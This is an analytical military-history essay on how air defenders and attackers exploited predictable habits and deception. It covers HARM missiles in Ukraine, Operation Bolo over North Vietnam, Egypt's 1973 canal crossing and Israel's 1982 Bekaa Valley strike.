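RUSI's later *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), which draws on interviews with Ukrainian air force personnel, gives a more modest picture of HARM's effect. The missiles opened gaps in the Russian defences for a short period, but Russian crews then learned to switch off their radars or, where batteries were close together, to shoot the HARMs down. Within 80 km of the front, Ukrainian pilots could generally survive only by flying low. The Russians shot down one aircraft from 150 km away even though it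 was flying below 50 feet.

A crew can protect its radar by switching it off, but some radar must stay on to shoot the missile down. A battery with neighbours can therefore keep defending its area during an attack, but a lone battery cannot if it has to shut down. Shooting missiles down also uses up interceptors, and by 2025 Russia was firing them faster than it could make them.

Ukraine has fired hundreds of HARMs, mostly to suppress batteries rather than destroy them, according to Justin Bronk in RUSI's *Ukraine's pilots are flying high-risk 'wild weasel' missions*. When a HARM approaches, Russian crews turn off their radars and move, which briefly lets HIMARS rockets or Storm Shadow cruise missiles reach nearby targets with less risk of interception. The trade outlet Army Recognition also reports shorter radar transmissions and a shift from destruction to suppression.

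Russian radar crews now routinely switch off when a HARM approaches, so Ukraine can choose when to open a gap in radar coverage. Under a mixed strategy, crews would sometimes keep transmitting, but those who did would risk losing their radar.

Nobody has published a count of HARM hits in Ukraine. Defence Blog's *Rare video shows HARM hit on Russian air defense system* reports that footage of one strike may be the first public video of a confirmed hit. The same outlet says pilots launch the missile towards an approximate area, where it finds a radar by itself. The pilot is far away and the missile sends back no pictures, so the lack of footage does not prove that HARMs usually miss. Successful attack drone strikes are much easier to count because the drones film their own approach.

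Russia, as the attacker, has had similar trouble. It has Kh-31P and Kh-58 anti-radiation missiles, but early in the war its air force could not reliably find and destroy Ukraine's mobile SA-11 and SA-8 batteries, according to RUSI's *Getting Serious About SEAD*.

Bronk reports in RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026) that Ukrainian MiG-29s and a few Su-27s were still firing HARMs to suppress Russian batteries in the summer of 2026. By then Russian defences were overstretched, because Ukrainian long-range drones had forced Russia to move batteries from the front to protect refineries and other targets. Ukrainian fighters were getting more chances to strike well behind the lines. HARMs may have helped, but thinner defences alone would have produced the same improvement.

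Staying silent also protects a radar less against weapons that find it by sight. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Lessons from the Frontlines* describes Ukrainian drones locating missile radars 50 km behind the front for precision strikes. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Set Record for Destroying Russian Air Defense Systems and Radar Stations* (2026) reports that a record number of Russian air-defence systems, particularly radar stations, were destroyed in September 2026. Its illustration shows a Buk-M3 missile system destroyed by a strike drone.

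A fairer test of HARM would compare how many Storm Shadows reach their targets with and without a HARM attack just before them. Even that could mislead, because planners would probably save HARMs for the best-defended targets, where more Storm Shadows would fail anyway.

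## Operation Bolo and North Vietnam's ground-controlled fighters, 1967

North Vietnam's fighter pilots, like its missile crews, tried to fight only when the odds suited them, and ground controllers largely made that decision. In Operation Bolo, on 2 January 1967, American pilots exploited the controllers' habits by flying F-4 Phantom fighters so that they looked like F-105 bombers on radar.

### Which aircraft the controllers attacked

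The MiG-21 was a small, fast Soviet interceptor with heat-seeking missiles, and North Vietnam had perhaps 16 of them. Controllers steered them towards formations of F-105s, which manoeuvred poorly when loaded with bombs. The MiG pilots often did not need to shoot to stop a bombing run, because an F-105 pilot under attack would usually drop his bombs early to gain speed. In December 1966 MiGs forced aircraft on about a fifth of American strike sorties to drop their bombs early. American rules forbade attacks on the MiGs' airfields, so the MiG pilots were safe once they landed.

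The controllers were generally more careful with Phantoms, which carried eight air-to-air missiles. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *OPERATION BOLO*, the MiGs started a fight only when they had a clear advantage. However, Angevine (2020), in *Adapting to Disruption*, notes that MiG-21s shot down two Phantoms in October 1966.

The Americans had lost few aircraft in air combat before Bolo, and the bombs that never reached their targets were a bigger problem. Time's *the war off at the elbow*, published days after the operation, counted ten American and 27 North Vietnamese losses in the 23 months before it.

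### How American habits made the disguise possible

Controllers could pick out the F-105s because the Americans kept flying the same way. Halvorsen, an Air Force historian, writes in *OPERATION BOLO* that American formations used the same approaches "time after time". Analysts in Hanoi had learned to tell F-105s from Phantoms by their radio frequencies and call signs. The pilots could not have changed all of this, because geography and the rules of engagement left them few routes and targets (Air Force Magazine, 1998).

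The F-105s also carried jamming pods, which had made the SA-2 missiles much less effective since the autumn. Phantoms had none because the pods were scarce, so jamming suggested that a formation was made up of F-105s.

These regularities helped the controllers on ordinary days but also gave the Americans a pattern to copy. In the decoy game, a battery should respond whenever it estimates the chance of a real target at more than one in four. A controller watching a formation fly the F-105s' usual route with the F-105s' jamming must have been almost certain that the target was real.

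Accounts differ on who thought of exploiting this. The U.S. Air Force's official history credits the commander of Seventh Air Force, which ran the bombing. Air Force Magazine credits Colonel Robin Olds, head of the Phantom wing at Ubon in Thailand, who had raised the idea with the Seventh Air Force commander at a cocktail party.

Under the plan, seven flights of four Phantoms from Ubon would use the F-105s' refuelling areas, routes, heights and speeds, and carry borrowed jamming pods. Planners expected a MiG to run out of fuel after about 55 minutes, so the flights would arrive five minutes apart to keep Phantoms overhead for at least that long. A second force from Da Nang in South Vietnam would cover the eastern airfields and block the way to China, so the MiG pilots would have to fight or run out of fuel.

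The planners kept other American aircraft out of the area, so the first Phantom crews could fire at any radar contact without identifying it by eye.

The Phantoms probably did not use F-105 call signs as part of their disguise. The official history says that they did, but it also gives the second flight's call sign as "Ford". According to Air Force Magazine, all the Ubon flights were named after cars, which dismayed Olds because he wanted names like those of F-105 flights. Phantom escorts normally used car names, so an alert analyst in Hanoi might have recognised them, but either nobody did or the warning came too late.

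### 2 January 1967

Bad weather had delayed the operation by a day. Olds agreed to go ahead despite a poor forecast, partly because the pods were on loan for only seven days. Two C-130s circled over the Gulf of Tonkin, carrying linguists who listened to the North Vietnamese controllers and pilots.

Olds led the first flight in at 480 knots. At the Red River the crews sped up to 540 knots and spread to about 1,500 feet apart, the formation that F-105s used to get the most from their pods. They reached Phuc Yen, the main MiG-21 base, at 15:00 and found no MiGs. Cloud covered the ground up to about 7,000 feet, and the North Vietnamese controllers had delayed the MiGs' take-off by about 15 minutes. They often kept their fighters on the ground in such weather because the bombing was likely to be inaccurate.

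Olds flew on to the south-east and then turned back. One crew picked up a fast radar contact 17 miles ahead, but it passed beneath them and they lost it. The second flight was now almost due, so Olds cancelled the permission to fire at unidentified contacts in case the Phantoms shot at each other. Because of the late take-off, the Americans had lost one of their main advantages before the fight began.

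The second flight arrived at 15:05, just as MiGs began to climb out of the cloud. The controllers sent some towards the Phantoms from the front and others from behind, so that a crew turning to meet one group would expose its tail to the other. The second flight saw a MiG behind Olds and warned him. Olds fired several missiles at another MiG without success, then rolled above a third as it turned, dropped in behind it and blew off its right wing.

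The third flight joined at 15:10. In about 12 minutes, 12 Phantoms fought between 11 and 14 MiGs and claimed to have shot down seven. The last four flights from Ubon arrived after the fight had ended.

The force from Da Nang flew up the coast, judged the weather too bad and stayed out. As a result, nobody closed the airfields or the route to China, and MiG pilots could escape by diving into the cloud. Yet both the National Museum and the LeMay Center's *March Doctrine Paragon* (2025), an Air Force doctrine lesson, describe the Da Nang force as taking up its blocking position. They appear to have retold the plan rather than what happened.

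### Seven MiGs or five

American accounts generally report no U.S. losses, but Trevithick's *Spies Helped the U.S. Air Force* mentions one. This may be a mistake, since *Time* reported only one damaged Phantom, hit by pieces of a disintegrating MiG.

Vietnamese records list five MiG-21s lost and name their pilots, who all ejected safely. Most of the MiGs that American crews hit fell into cloud, so the crews could not see whether they crashed, and one or two may have recovered. The Vietnamese list may also be incomplete. According to *Vietnamese Fighter Ace Nguyễn Văn Cốc* (Chopra, 2020), Cốc was also shot down that day, but the list does not name him.

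Vietnamese claims need the same caution. *Operation Bolo, 2 Jan 1967* (2002) reports that the MiG-21 regiment claimed nine F-105s in December 1966, five of them on two days when the U.S. Air Force recorded no losses in air combat.

The estimates of how many MiG-21s North Vietnam had also vary, from 16 in Air Force Magazine to between 20 and 25 in Time. The share of the force that it lost therefore depends on two uncertain numbers:

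| | Force of 16 | Force of 20 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven lost | 44% | 28% to 35% |
| Five lost | 31% | 20% to 25% |

The common claim that Bolo destroyed half of the MiG-21s is therefore at or above the top of the range. The lost aircraft were also easier to replace than these percentages suggest, because more MiG-21s were in crates at Phuc Yen. The pilots returned to combat. Vũ Ngọc Đỉnh, one of the five on the list, received credit for an F-105 on 30 April and in November shared credit for an EB-66 jamming aircraft with another of the five, according to Wikipedia's *Vũ Ngọc Đỉnh*.

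### How much the disguise contributed

The best evidence that the disguise worked is the North Vietnamese pilots' radio calls, which the C-130s intercepted. Trevithick quotes a declassified Air Force study of these calls, in which one pilot complained that the sky was full of F-4s and asked, "Where are the F-105s? You briefed us to expect F-105s!" The Air Force wrote the study for its own use, so it had less reason to embellish the account than it would have had for the press.

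The radio calls do not show how many MiGs would have taken off anyway. From early September the MiGs had flown on all but four days, and Time reported that controllers usually sent them up when American aircraft approached that area. Ordinary Phantoms might also have met MiGs, but probably fewer, and their pilots would have been warier.

The Americans also had to shoot down the MiGs once they were in the air. The shots described in the official history add up to about 17 radar-guided Sparrow missiles and 13 heat-seeking Sidewinders. Angevine puts their success rates over the 1965–68 bombing campaign at less than 9 per cent for the Sparrow and about 15 per cent for the Sidewinder. At those rates, 30 missiles would have brought down about three MiGs, less than half the number the Americans claimed.

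Several things could explain the difference, though one fight is not enough to tell how much each mattered. A pilot who expects a loaded bomber is an easier target, and at least two of the victims seem not to have seen the Phantom behind them. Olds's mechanics had spent days checking the aircraft, and the crews had orders not to try to out-turn the MiGs. Luck could also have helped, since missiles with an average hit rate would score seven or more hits from 30 shots about 4 per cent of the time.

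Bolo is famous partly because it succeeded. Most of the detailed accounts come from the U.S. Air Force and its historians, museum and supporters. A similar trick failed three days later, and accounts of the success that followed give that failure only a sentence or two.

### The lull and the new attacks

On 3 and 4 January, MiGs forced American weather-reconnaissance aircraft to turn back. These aircraft flew alone, so on 5 January two Phantoms flew a similar route close enough together to look like one aircraft. No MiGs came that day, but when the Phantoms tried again on 6 January, four MiG-21s intercepted them, and the Americans claimed to have shot down two. The controllers had again sent fighters against what looked like an easy target, only four days after Bolo.

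The MiGs then became much less active, though accounts differ on how long this lasted. Air Force Magazine describes a three-month stand-down, and the LeMay Center claims four months of freedom from North Vietnamese air attacks. The official history describes a lull of only about two months, and says that the monsoon limited flying as much as the need for retraining did. On 10 March two MiG-21s made a pass at F-105s attacking a steel mill, and in April MiG-17s attacked in groups of eight or more.

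The North Vietnamese had also held back after a much smaller defeat. *Air Tactics Against NVN Air/Ground Defenses* (Porter, 1967) reports that Phantoms shot down two MiG-17s in July 1965 and that American pilots rarely saw a MiG for the next six months. The lull in early 1967 was shorter, even though the losses were heavier, so it is weak evidence of how much damage Bolo had done.

In April 1967 Washington lifted its ban on attacking the airfields. By 3 May American aircraft had destroyed perhaps 29 MiGs on the ground, about four times as many as they claimed in Bolo, though some of the 29 were doubtful. Heavy air fighting followed in May. North Vietnam grounded its fighters several times between June and August while it worked on new tactics, so these losses probably did at least as much as Bolo to change its tactics.

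The MiG-21s returned with a better method of attack. Controllers guided them in at low altitude, where American radar had trouble detecting them, until they were behind the formation. The pilots then climbed quickly, made one high-speed pass and left. The pilots had preferred to attack from behind before Bolo too, but the low approach made them much harder to spot. On 23 August Olds led a force of 52 aircraft and lost three of them, while one MiG was damaged. By Angevine's figures, the Americans lost 18 aircraft in fights with MiG-21s from August 1967 to February 1968 and shot down only five.

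The pilots still depended on their controllers, as Syrian pilots did against Israel in 1982. But a pilot who makes a single fast pass from behind risks little even if the target turns out to be a Phantom. In the decoy game, this tactic lowers *c*, the loss from responding to a false target. The controllers could keep responding predictably because an ambush like Bolo would now gain the Americans much less.

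The Americans exploited this dependence again in August 1972, when the Air Force opened a centre in Thailand that combined radar tracks with intercepted conversations between MiG pilots and their controllers to warn American crews. The official history gives a kill ratio of four to one in the Air Force's favour between August and mid-October, which it credits to better tactics as well as better control. The Americans also kept their own route habits. That December the B-52s flew to Hanoi along what *Patterns and Predictability* calls a "well-used track", beside the same ridge near Phuc Yen where Olds had fought.

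## Egypt's use of Israeli doctrine in the October War of 1973

Egypt planned its campaign of October 1973 around what it expected the Israeli army and air force to do. Egypt and Syria attacked together on 6 October to win back land that Israel had taken in the Six-Day War of 1967. The Egyptians crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai peninsula, while the Syrians attacked the Golan Heights.

### What Israel expected to do

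In 1967 Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground in a single morning. Israeli tanks then reached the canal within four days, often with little or no infantry beside them. Gawrych, in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a study for the U.S. Army, argues that Israel owed this victory to intelligence, aircraft and tanks, and prepared to win the next war in the same way. By 1973 the air force received more than half of the defence budget. The army had turned some infantry brigades into tank units and neglected its artillery because it expected aircraft to provide fire support instead. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) likewise concludes that the Israelis thought their forces needed little change.

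Most Israeli soldiers were reservists, so the plans depended on warning. The head of military intelligence promised 48 hours' notice, during which the reserves would mobilise and the air force would destroy the Arab missile batteries. If the Egyptians crossed the canal, a regular division with about 300 tanks would drive to the water and defeat them there. Two reserve armoured divisions would follow if necessary. Small forts along the bank, called the Bar-Lev Line, would report where the Egyptians were crossing.

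Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted to hold a strip of land and inflict heavy losses, so that Israel and the United States would have to negotiate. He did not need to defeat the Israeli army to do this, so Egyptian planners could choose a battle close to the Suez Canal, where Israel's usual response would bring it the heaviest losses.

### Dulling the alarm

Egyptian troops rehearsed the crossing for years in full view of the forts. According to the CIA, Israel knew how the crossing would work by the end of 1971. That December the Israelis watched Egyptian engineers cut through a practice sand wall with water hoses, but did not realise that Egypt would use the method in war. Israel had built a sand wall about 50 feet high along its own bank and planned on the Egyptians taking six to eight hours to breach it, but with hoses they often needed only two or three.

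In May 1973 Arab military activity led Israel to call up some reservists at great expense, although its intelligence service thought war very unlikely. No attack came, and commanders were more inclined to trust the service when similar signs appeared in the autumn.

Egypt had announced its annual manoeuvres well in advance. Units marched to the canal, trained and withdrew, leaving some men hidden behind the embankment. On 4 October the government announced that it was demobilising 20,000 troops. Platoon commanders learned of the war only six hours before it began.

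An exercise that looks exactly like preparation for an attack gives observers no reason to change their estimate of how likely an attack is. Israeli intelligence started with a very low estimate because it believed Egypt would not fight without a stronger air force. American analysts made the same mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *CIA declassified intel files reveal briefings on Israel* (2016) quotes an assessment from the day before the war that the Egyptian exercises did not appear to be preparations for an offensive.

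Other signs should have raised the estimated likelihood of war. The Soviet Union, for example, suddenly flew its officials' families out of Egypt and Syria. Penney (2012), in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, cites an American review that called the available intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate". Egypt's deception succeeded partly because it confirmed what Israeli and American analysts already believed. Gawrych thinks Egyptian accounts exaggerate how skilful it was.

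At about 04:30 on 6 October, a trusted source warned Israel that an attack would begin at 18:00, but it began at 14:05. The Israeli commander on the Sinai front had told his tank crews to start taking up their final positions at 16:00, so most of the tanks were still well behind the canal.

### Infantry waiting for the tanks

The first wave of 8,000 Egyptians crossed in rubber boats, bypassed the forts and set up ambushes facing inland. Many carried the RPG-7, a shoulder-fired rocket with a range of a few hundred metres. Others had the Sagger, a missile steered by its operator through a wire, with a range of about 3,000 metres, roughly the effective range of an Israeli tank's gun. In 1967 Egyptian infantry had lacked weapons to stop tanks at close range and often had to run.

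The Egyptians also had a good idea of where the tanks would go. The forts held only about 460 men, but Israeli soldiers were taught never to abandon their wounded or dead. The CIA reports that the Egyptian command knew this and used it to plan the ambushes that caused the worst of the Israeli losses. Small groups of tanks drove towards the forts without infantry, and Egyptian soldiers were waiting for them.

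Gawrych reports that the Israeli division had 291 tanks when the war began and about 100 by the end of the next morning. The CIA puts the number of tanks knocked out in the first 24 hours at 150 to 160, though workshops returned many to service within hours or days. The front commander did not tell the garrisons to leave until about 20 hours into the war, by which time the Egyptians had surrounded nearly all the forts.

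The Israelis had also expected one or two main crossings, which their reserve could counterattack. Instead, five Egyptian divisions crossed along the length of the canal without a main effort, and Israeli commanders lost hours looking for one.

### Aircraft against the missile belt

The Israelis had little artillery, so they relied on aircraft to stop the crossing. Egypt had placed about 30 SA-2, 20 SA-3 and 10 SA-6 missile units near the canal, along with more than 2,000 anti-aircraft guns. The SA-6 was mobile, and Israeli aircraft carried no equipment that could jam it. The missiles covered Sinai to about 20 km beyond the canal, so Egyptian planners limited the bridgehead to a depth of 12 to 15 km.

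The Egyptians expected Israeli aircraft to attack their bridges over the Suez Canal, so they placed strong air defences close enough to protect them. They also built dummy bridges, which drew some of the bombs. Israeli pilots hit real bridges too, but Egyptian engineers could replace a damaged section in about an hour.

The CIA's figures show how losses changed when the air force gave up on the bridges on 10 October:

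| Front and period | Aircraft lost | Sorties | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian front, 6–9 October | 32 | 1,897 | 1.69% |
| Egyptian front, rest of the war | 19 | about 6,500 | 0.29% |
| Syrian front, 6–13 October | 43 | 1,541 (attack sorties only) | 2.79% |

At the early loss rate, Israel would have lost about 142 aircraft, or 40 per cent of its air force, in its roughly 8,400 sorties on the Egyptian front. It actually lost 51 there.

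Israel is commonly said to have lost about 50 aircraft in some 1,220 sorties across both fronts in the first three days, a loss rate of 4.1 per cent. The aircraft figure is plausible, since Gawrych reports 44 lost in the first 54 hours. The sortie figure looks low beside the CIA's count, possibly because it leaves out patrols against enemy aircraft. Even the highest daily loss rate in the CIA's figures for the Egyptian front, 2.86 per cent, was below the 3.9 per cent of the first day of the 1967 war.

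The CIA calls the Egyptian defences "dismal" at shooting down aircraft, but credits them with protecting the army. Israeli pilots could cope with the defences by staying above 10,000 feet, but their bombs were then much less accurate. Unlike in 1967, they could rarely circle in search of targets, and Egyptian columns jammed together at the bridges often escaped attack.

### Operation Model 5

On the Golan, the Israeli air force tried to destroy the missiles first. Operation Model 5, on 7 October, followed a prepared plan for attacking every Syrian battery on that front. The aircraft were to approach at very low altitude, below radar coverage, then climb and drop unguided bombs.

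The planners used old photographs, and the batteries had since moved. The Israelis destroyed one battery and lost six Phantoms. Most of the damage to the aircraft that returned came from radar-guided guns, which were especially dangerous to aircraft flying so low.

Israel had relied on the Syrian batteries being where it had last seen them. Flying in low might have worked against batteries in known positions, but aircrews who had to search for them spent longer within reach of the guns. Israel spent the next nine years developing a better way to counter the missiles, and used it against Syria in 1982.

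### The counterattack of 8 October

By the morning of 8 October, much of two reserve armoured divisions had reached Sinai. The Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, had planned a limited attack for that day. Avraham Adan's division would drive south parallel to the canal, staying at least three kilometres away to avoid the thickest missile fire. Ariel Sharon's division would wait nearby in support. The plan also ruled out any attempt to reach the forts.

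Shortly after midnight the front commander, Shmuel Gonen, changed the plan. He expected the Egyptians to collapse and wanted Adan to approach the forts and prepare to cross the canal.

Adan had 183 tanks in three brigades but only four self-propelled guns. The air support he expected did not come, because most of the aircraft were over the Golan. His leading brigade drove too far inland and missed the northern edge of the Egyptian positions. It then had to turn west and attack them from the front.

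Gawrych describes two assaults near the Firdan bridge:

- At 11:00 one battalion attacked with about 25 tanks. It came within 800 metres of the canal before missiles, tanks and artillery destroyed 18 of them.
- At 13:30 two battalions set off together, but Egyptian fire stopped one of them. The other charged on with 25 tanks and lost 18. Egyptian intelligence had warned the defenders, who captured the battalion's commander.

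By evening Adan had about 100 working tanks. He later wrote that the Israelis had been "prisoners of our own doctrine", which required them to attack quickly and carry the war into enemy territory.

The shortage of infantry only partly explains why Adan's attack failed. Elazar's original plan had allowed for the Egyptian missiles, but Gonen abandoned it because of optimistic reports. He also sent Sharon's division south mid-battle, then called it back too late to help. Each assault brought only about a seventh of Adan's tanks to the Egyptian positions. A coordinated attack by the whole division might have done better even without more infantry.

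### Israel changes its tactics

A Sagger took 20 to 30 seconds to reach its maximum range, and its operator had to guide it all the way. A tank moving at 20 km/h can travel about 140 metres in 25 seconds, perhaps far enough to reach cover. Israeli units began to assign one tank to watch for launches and warn the others. Crews also fired at the launch point, which could distract the operator and make the missile miss. Israeli units got the best results by sending infantry with the tanks to deal with the missile teams, while the tanks protected the infantry from enemy tanks.

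The change took several days. On 9 October Sharon ignored an order to avoid costly battles and lost about 50 tanks in counterattacks. After that, the Israelis mostly held their ground.

Egypt planned to pause and let Israel wear itself out with more charges. Egyptian units made small attacks every day, which the CIA thinks were probably meant to provoke the Israelis into charging. Each time, tanks advanced with infantry behind them in armoured carriers, and the infantry got out about two kilometres from the Israelis and walked. The Israeli gunners had learned what to expect and beat off most of the attacks easily.

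### Egypt advances on 14 October

Syria was losing on the Golan and asked Egypt to relieve the pressure. Sadat ordered an advance towards the Sinai passes, which lay 50 to 55 km from the canal and far beyond the missile cover. His chief of staff and both army commanders objected. The war minister could only postpone the attack by a day, to 14 October.

Four Egyptian armoured brigades and one mechanised brigade attacked across open ground, with the sun in their eyes, against Israelis waiting in defensive positions. Gawrych puts Egyptian losses at about 250 tanks, more than in the whole war until then, while the CIA puts them at more than 200. One Egyptian brigade lost 60 of its 124 tanks in less than eight hours. Israeli losses were very small.

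Israeli tanks may have contributed more to this defeat than aircraft did, although the usual explanation is that the Egyptians left their missile cover. The CIA reports that one Egyptian division lost 118 of its 200 to 210 attacking tanks, almost all to Israeli tank fire. The Egyptians had also left the prepared positions from which their infantry had fought well. They would probably have suffered heavy losses even with missile cover.

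On the night of 15/16 October the Israelis began to cross the canal. Their plan allowed one day for the crossing and another to surround the Egyptian Third Army. Gawrych thinks this timetable reflected the old assumption that the Egyptians would collapse as they had in 1967. One Israeli brigade started with 97 tanks and had 41 left after a night of fighting. The Israelis did not complete the encirclement until 24 October.

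But the crossing did solve the missile problem. Israeli tanks and other ground troops destroyed batteries on the far bank, and aircraft could then support them much more freely. Israel had expected the reverse, with aircraft clearing the way for tanks.

### How much doctrine explains

Gawrych argues that Israel lost the early battles because it had prepared to repeat 1967. He wrote partly to warn the U.S. Army after its own quick victory over Iraq in 1991, which gave him a reason to stress overconfidence. The ambushes around the forts are the best evidence for his argument. The Egyptians planned for the rescue attempts, and the trap would have caught far fewer tanks if the Israelis had evacuated the forts at once or sent infantry ahead. Israeli crews also became harder to kill after they changed tactics, although the Egyptians still had the same missiles. The new tactics may not explain all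 of the improvement, because by then the reserves had arrived and the Israelis were more often defending than attacking.

The other reading is that surprise, numbers and new weapons would have hurt an army with any doctrine. Events on the Golan support this, since numbers and surprise could evidently cause terrible losses there without a trap like the one at the forts. In the opening assault, 181 Israeli tanks faced about 950 Syrian ones. Although Syria used far fewer anti-tank missiles than Egypt and the Israelis fought mainly on the defensive, one Israeli brigade fell from 90 tanks to 15 by the second day.

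The Israeli plan for Sinai was also never properly tested. It called for two days' warning, and none of the three regular armoured brigades was in its planned position when the attack began. With more tanks at the canal, the Israelis might have disrupted the crossing, or they might have lost more tanks to the opening bombardment.

The effect of the new anti-tank weapons is harder to judge. The CIA believed that missiles caused most Israeli tank losses in the first two or three days, but that enemy tanks accounted for at least 75 per cent of the Israeli tanks destroyed over the whole war. In a sample of 119 disabled Israeli tanks, Sagger missiles had definitely destroyed only eight. The sample left out tanks that the Israelis had repaired and those in Egyptian hands, many of which Saggers had probably hit.

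Changing tactics helped the Israelis less in the air. Flying higher saved aircraft but made the bombing less accurate, so the Egyptian army benefited whether the pilots flew low or high. Any air force without a reliable way to destroy the missiles would have faced the same choice. Doctrine mattered mainly because Israel had little artillery to use instead of aircraft.

Egypt's conduct was at least as rigid as Israel's. The CIA describes Egyptian troops as trained to carry out a fixed sequence of actions, so that they could cross the canal with little direction from above. This worked until they had to improvise, first in the advance of 14 October and then against the Israeli crossing. Israel had known the main steps of the Egyptian sequence since 1971, but on 6 October it had too few troops at the canal to use that knowledge.

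## Israel's attack on Syrian missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley, 1982

On 9 June 1982, three days after invading Lebanon, Israel attacked 19 Syrian missile batteries in and around the Bekaa Valley. Within about two hours none of them was transmitting, and Israel reported no aircraft lost. In 1973 it had lost six Phantoms while destroying one Syrian battery. Clary (1988) argues in *The Bekaa Valley*, a case study for American officers, that the Israeli plan exploited the Syrian crews' habits of leaving mobile batteries in one place and switching on their radars too often.

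### What the drones recorded

Syria moved missiles into the valley in April 1981, after Israel shot down two of its helicopters over Lebanon. The crews dug in their mobile SA-6s and left them in place for more than a year, so the Israelis could plot each position exactly. The crews also used more radars than they needed in practice engagements. Each practice gave Israel another chance to record the frequencies it needed for jamming and for anti-radiation missiles.

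Israeli drones did much of this work. The Mastiff carried a stabilised television camera and a panoramic camera, while the Scout carried receivers for radar signals. Both sent what they collected to command posts during flight. According to the Williams Foundation (2018), Israel also flew drones in the months before the war to trigger the Syrian radars. These flights served the same purpose as the Cold War ferrets without risking a crew.

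Israel may have had sources of data other than Syrian carelessness. In *The Bekaa Valley War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002), Rebecca Grant cites a claim by the journalist Seymour Hersh that clandestine operations in May 1982 produced a great deal of information on the missiles' frequencies and radar coverage.

Not all the batteries had stayed in place for a year. Grant interviewed David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli air force, and reports that the original plan covered 14 sites. On 8 June Ivry learned that drones had spotted five more SA-6 batteries moving in from the Golan Heights. In his chapter of *Airpower in 20th Century*, Ivry recalls recommending a day's delay because he had heard that the Syrian deployment was about to change.

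These five batteries give a rough idea of how much the first habit mattered. If Israel destroyed 17 of the 19, as Clary reports, it destroyed at least three of these five, so it could find and hit a battery that had arrived only a day or so earlier. The year of immobility made planning and rehearsal easier, but Israel could probably have managed without it, as long as the batteries did not move on the day of the attack. Ivry told Grant that knowing where all of them were that morning was a condition for attacking.

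### Nine exercises

Israel also tried to make the Syrians less alert to an attack. *The 1982 Israeli War in Lebanon* (Clarke and colleagues, 1983), a study by ten American officers, describes repeated Israeli exercises near the Lebanese border over 13 months. Syria stopped responding in any serious way after the fifth. Israel held eight exercises before what seemed to be the ninth turned out to be the invasion.

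Clary repeats this count and also applies it to the Palestinian forces in Lebanon. He cites Ewig's *Surprise from Zion* (1984), but Ewig is less precise, writing that the Palestinians had prepared perhaps four times for an Israeli attack that did not come. The exact figures seem to come from Clarke and colleagues, who describe how Syria reacted to the exercises but not how the Palestinians did.

Even if the count is right, the exercises can explain only why the invasion on 6 June was a surprise. By 9 June Israeli troops had been in Lebanon for three days and had clashed with Syrian troops, and Syria had just reinforced its missiles, so the batteries' crews must have known they were in a war zone. Ewig offers a better explanation for their surprise. Israel had never attacked the missile sites in Lebanon, so the Syrians may have concluded that Israel thought them too dangerous to attack. The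 Syrians had also seen most of the Israeli equipment before, but not this way of combining it.

The exercises probably helped Israel more as practice. Aircrews flew against dummy batteries in the Negev desert, and Ivry writes that the team directing the attack rehearsed it many times in simulation.

### Decoys, then the strike

Clarke and colleagues count 40 to 60 Syrian SA-6 launchers with 180 missiles ready to fire, and about 33 missiles on the older SA-2 and SA-3 launchers. Each SA-6 launcher carries three missiles, so the 180 figure assumes 60 launchers. With 40, the Syrians would have had a total of about 150 missiles ready instead of about 210. They also had 450 to 500 anti-aircraft guns.

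The attack began at 14:00 according to Ivry, or at 15:00 according to Clarke and colleagues. As it started, the Syrian command ordered its patrolling fighters to land, and within five minutes none was in the air. Ivry believes the order was meant to let the missile crews shoot at anything flying without identifying it first.

This order would have been sensible against real aircraft, but it made the crews easy to deceive. In the decoy game, it commits them to always turning on their radar, so the raider's best reply is to send decoys.

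Mastiffs and Scouts probably arrived first, to check the positions and frequencies. Clary thinks the crews largely ignored them because they were slow and had been familiar for a year. A large force of air-launched Samsons and ground-launched Delilahs followed. On radar, they resembled attacking aircraft in speed and appearance. The Syrians fired most of their available missiles at them.

According to both American studies, the decoys also approached with the afternoon sun behind them, which made it harder for crews to aim by eye, so they had to rely on radar. The effect was probably small, because at that hour in June the sun over the Bekaa is about 45 to 55 degrees above the horizon and would have hidden only aircraft that were already close or very high.

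Israel held back its main strike until the Syrian crews had emptied their launchers. An Israeli Boeing 707 carrying radio receivers confirmed that the radars were on and that the batteries had started their first reload. F-4 Phantoms then flew in fast and low behind hills and fired Shrike and Standard anti-radiation missiles. Because the Syrians had fired nearly everything at the first wave, most of their defence was helpless for a short period. They could have staggered their fire so that some launchers were always loaded.

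Several other attacks took place during this period:

- The 707 switched from listening to jamming, along with helicopters, ground stations and the attacking aircraft themselves.
- Rockets scattered chaff.
- Artillery and ground-launched missiles carrying cluster munitions hit the batteries, while the Mastiffs' television pictures helped the gunners correct their aim.

The timing mattered because jamming would also have interfered with Israel's own listening. Ivry told Grant that a commander has to know "when to jam and when not to jam".

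Once most of the radars were out of action, about 60 to 80 aircraft attacked the remaining radar vehicles and launchers with bombs and other weapons. Some crews kept firing without guidance and hit nothing. Others lit smoke too late to hide their sites, and it showed the pilots where to aim. Crews whose radars still worked switched them off.

Clary calls this last step futile. Silence can protect a crew from an anti-radiation missile, as it did in Serbia in 1999, but only if the attacker has no other way to find the battery. Israel had plotted the batteries' positions and was watching them with drones. To survive, a silent crew also needed to move, preferably before the attack.

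### Fighters on a repeated route

After about 20 minutes the Syrian command sent its fighters back up to disrupt the attack. Ivry recalls that formations came along the same route every three to five minutes, which let him place ambushes where they suited Israel best. The Syrian fighters flew low to look for the attacking aircraft. Radars in Syria could not detect the fighters at that height, and Israel had already knocked out the radars in Lebanon.

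Israeli jamming also cut Syrian pilots off from their ground controllers. The pilots depended on controllers for interceptions, as North Vietnamese pilots had, and seemed not to know what to do without them. One witness on the ground saw a group of Syrian fighters flying figures of eight. According to Clary, the MiGs' warning receivers covered only the nose and tail, so Israeli pilots attacked from the side.

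Ivry sent in one group of four fighters at a time and kept the rest waiting, mainly so that Israeli pilots would not shoot at each other. Each fight lasted a minute or two. He says Syria lost 26 aircraft in 40 minutes and Israel lost none, while Clary puts Syrian losses at 23.

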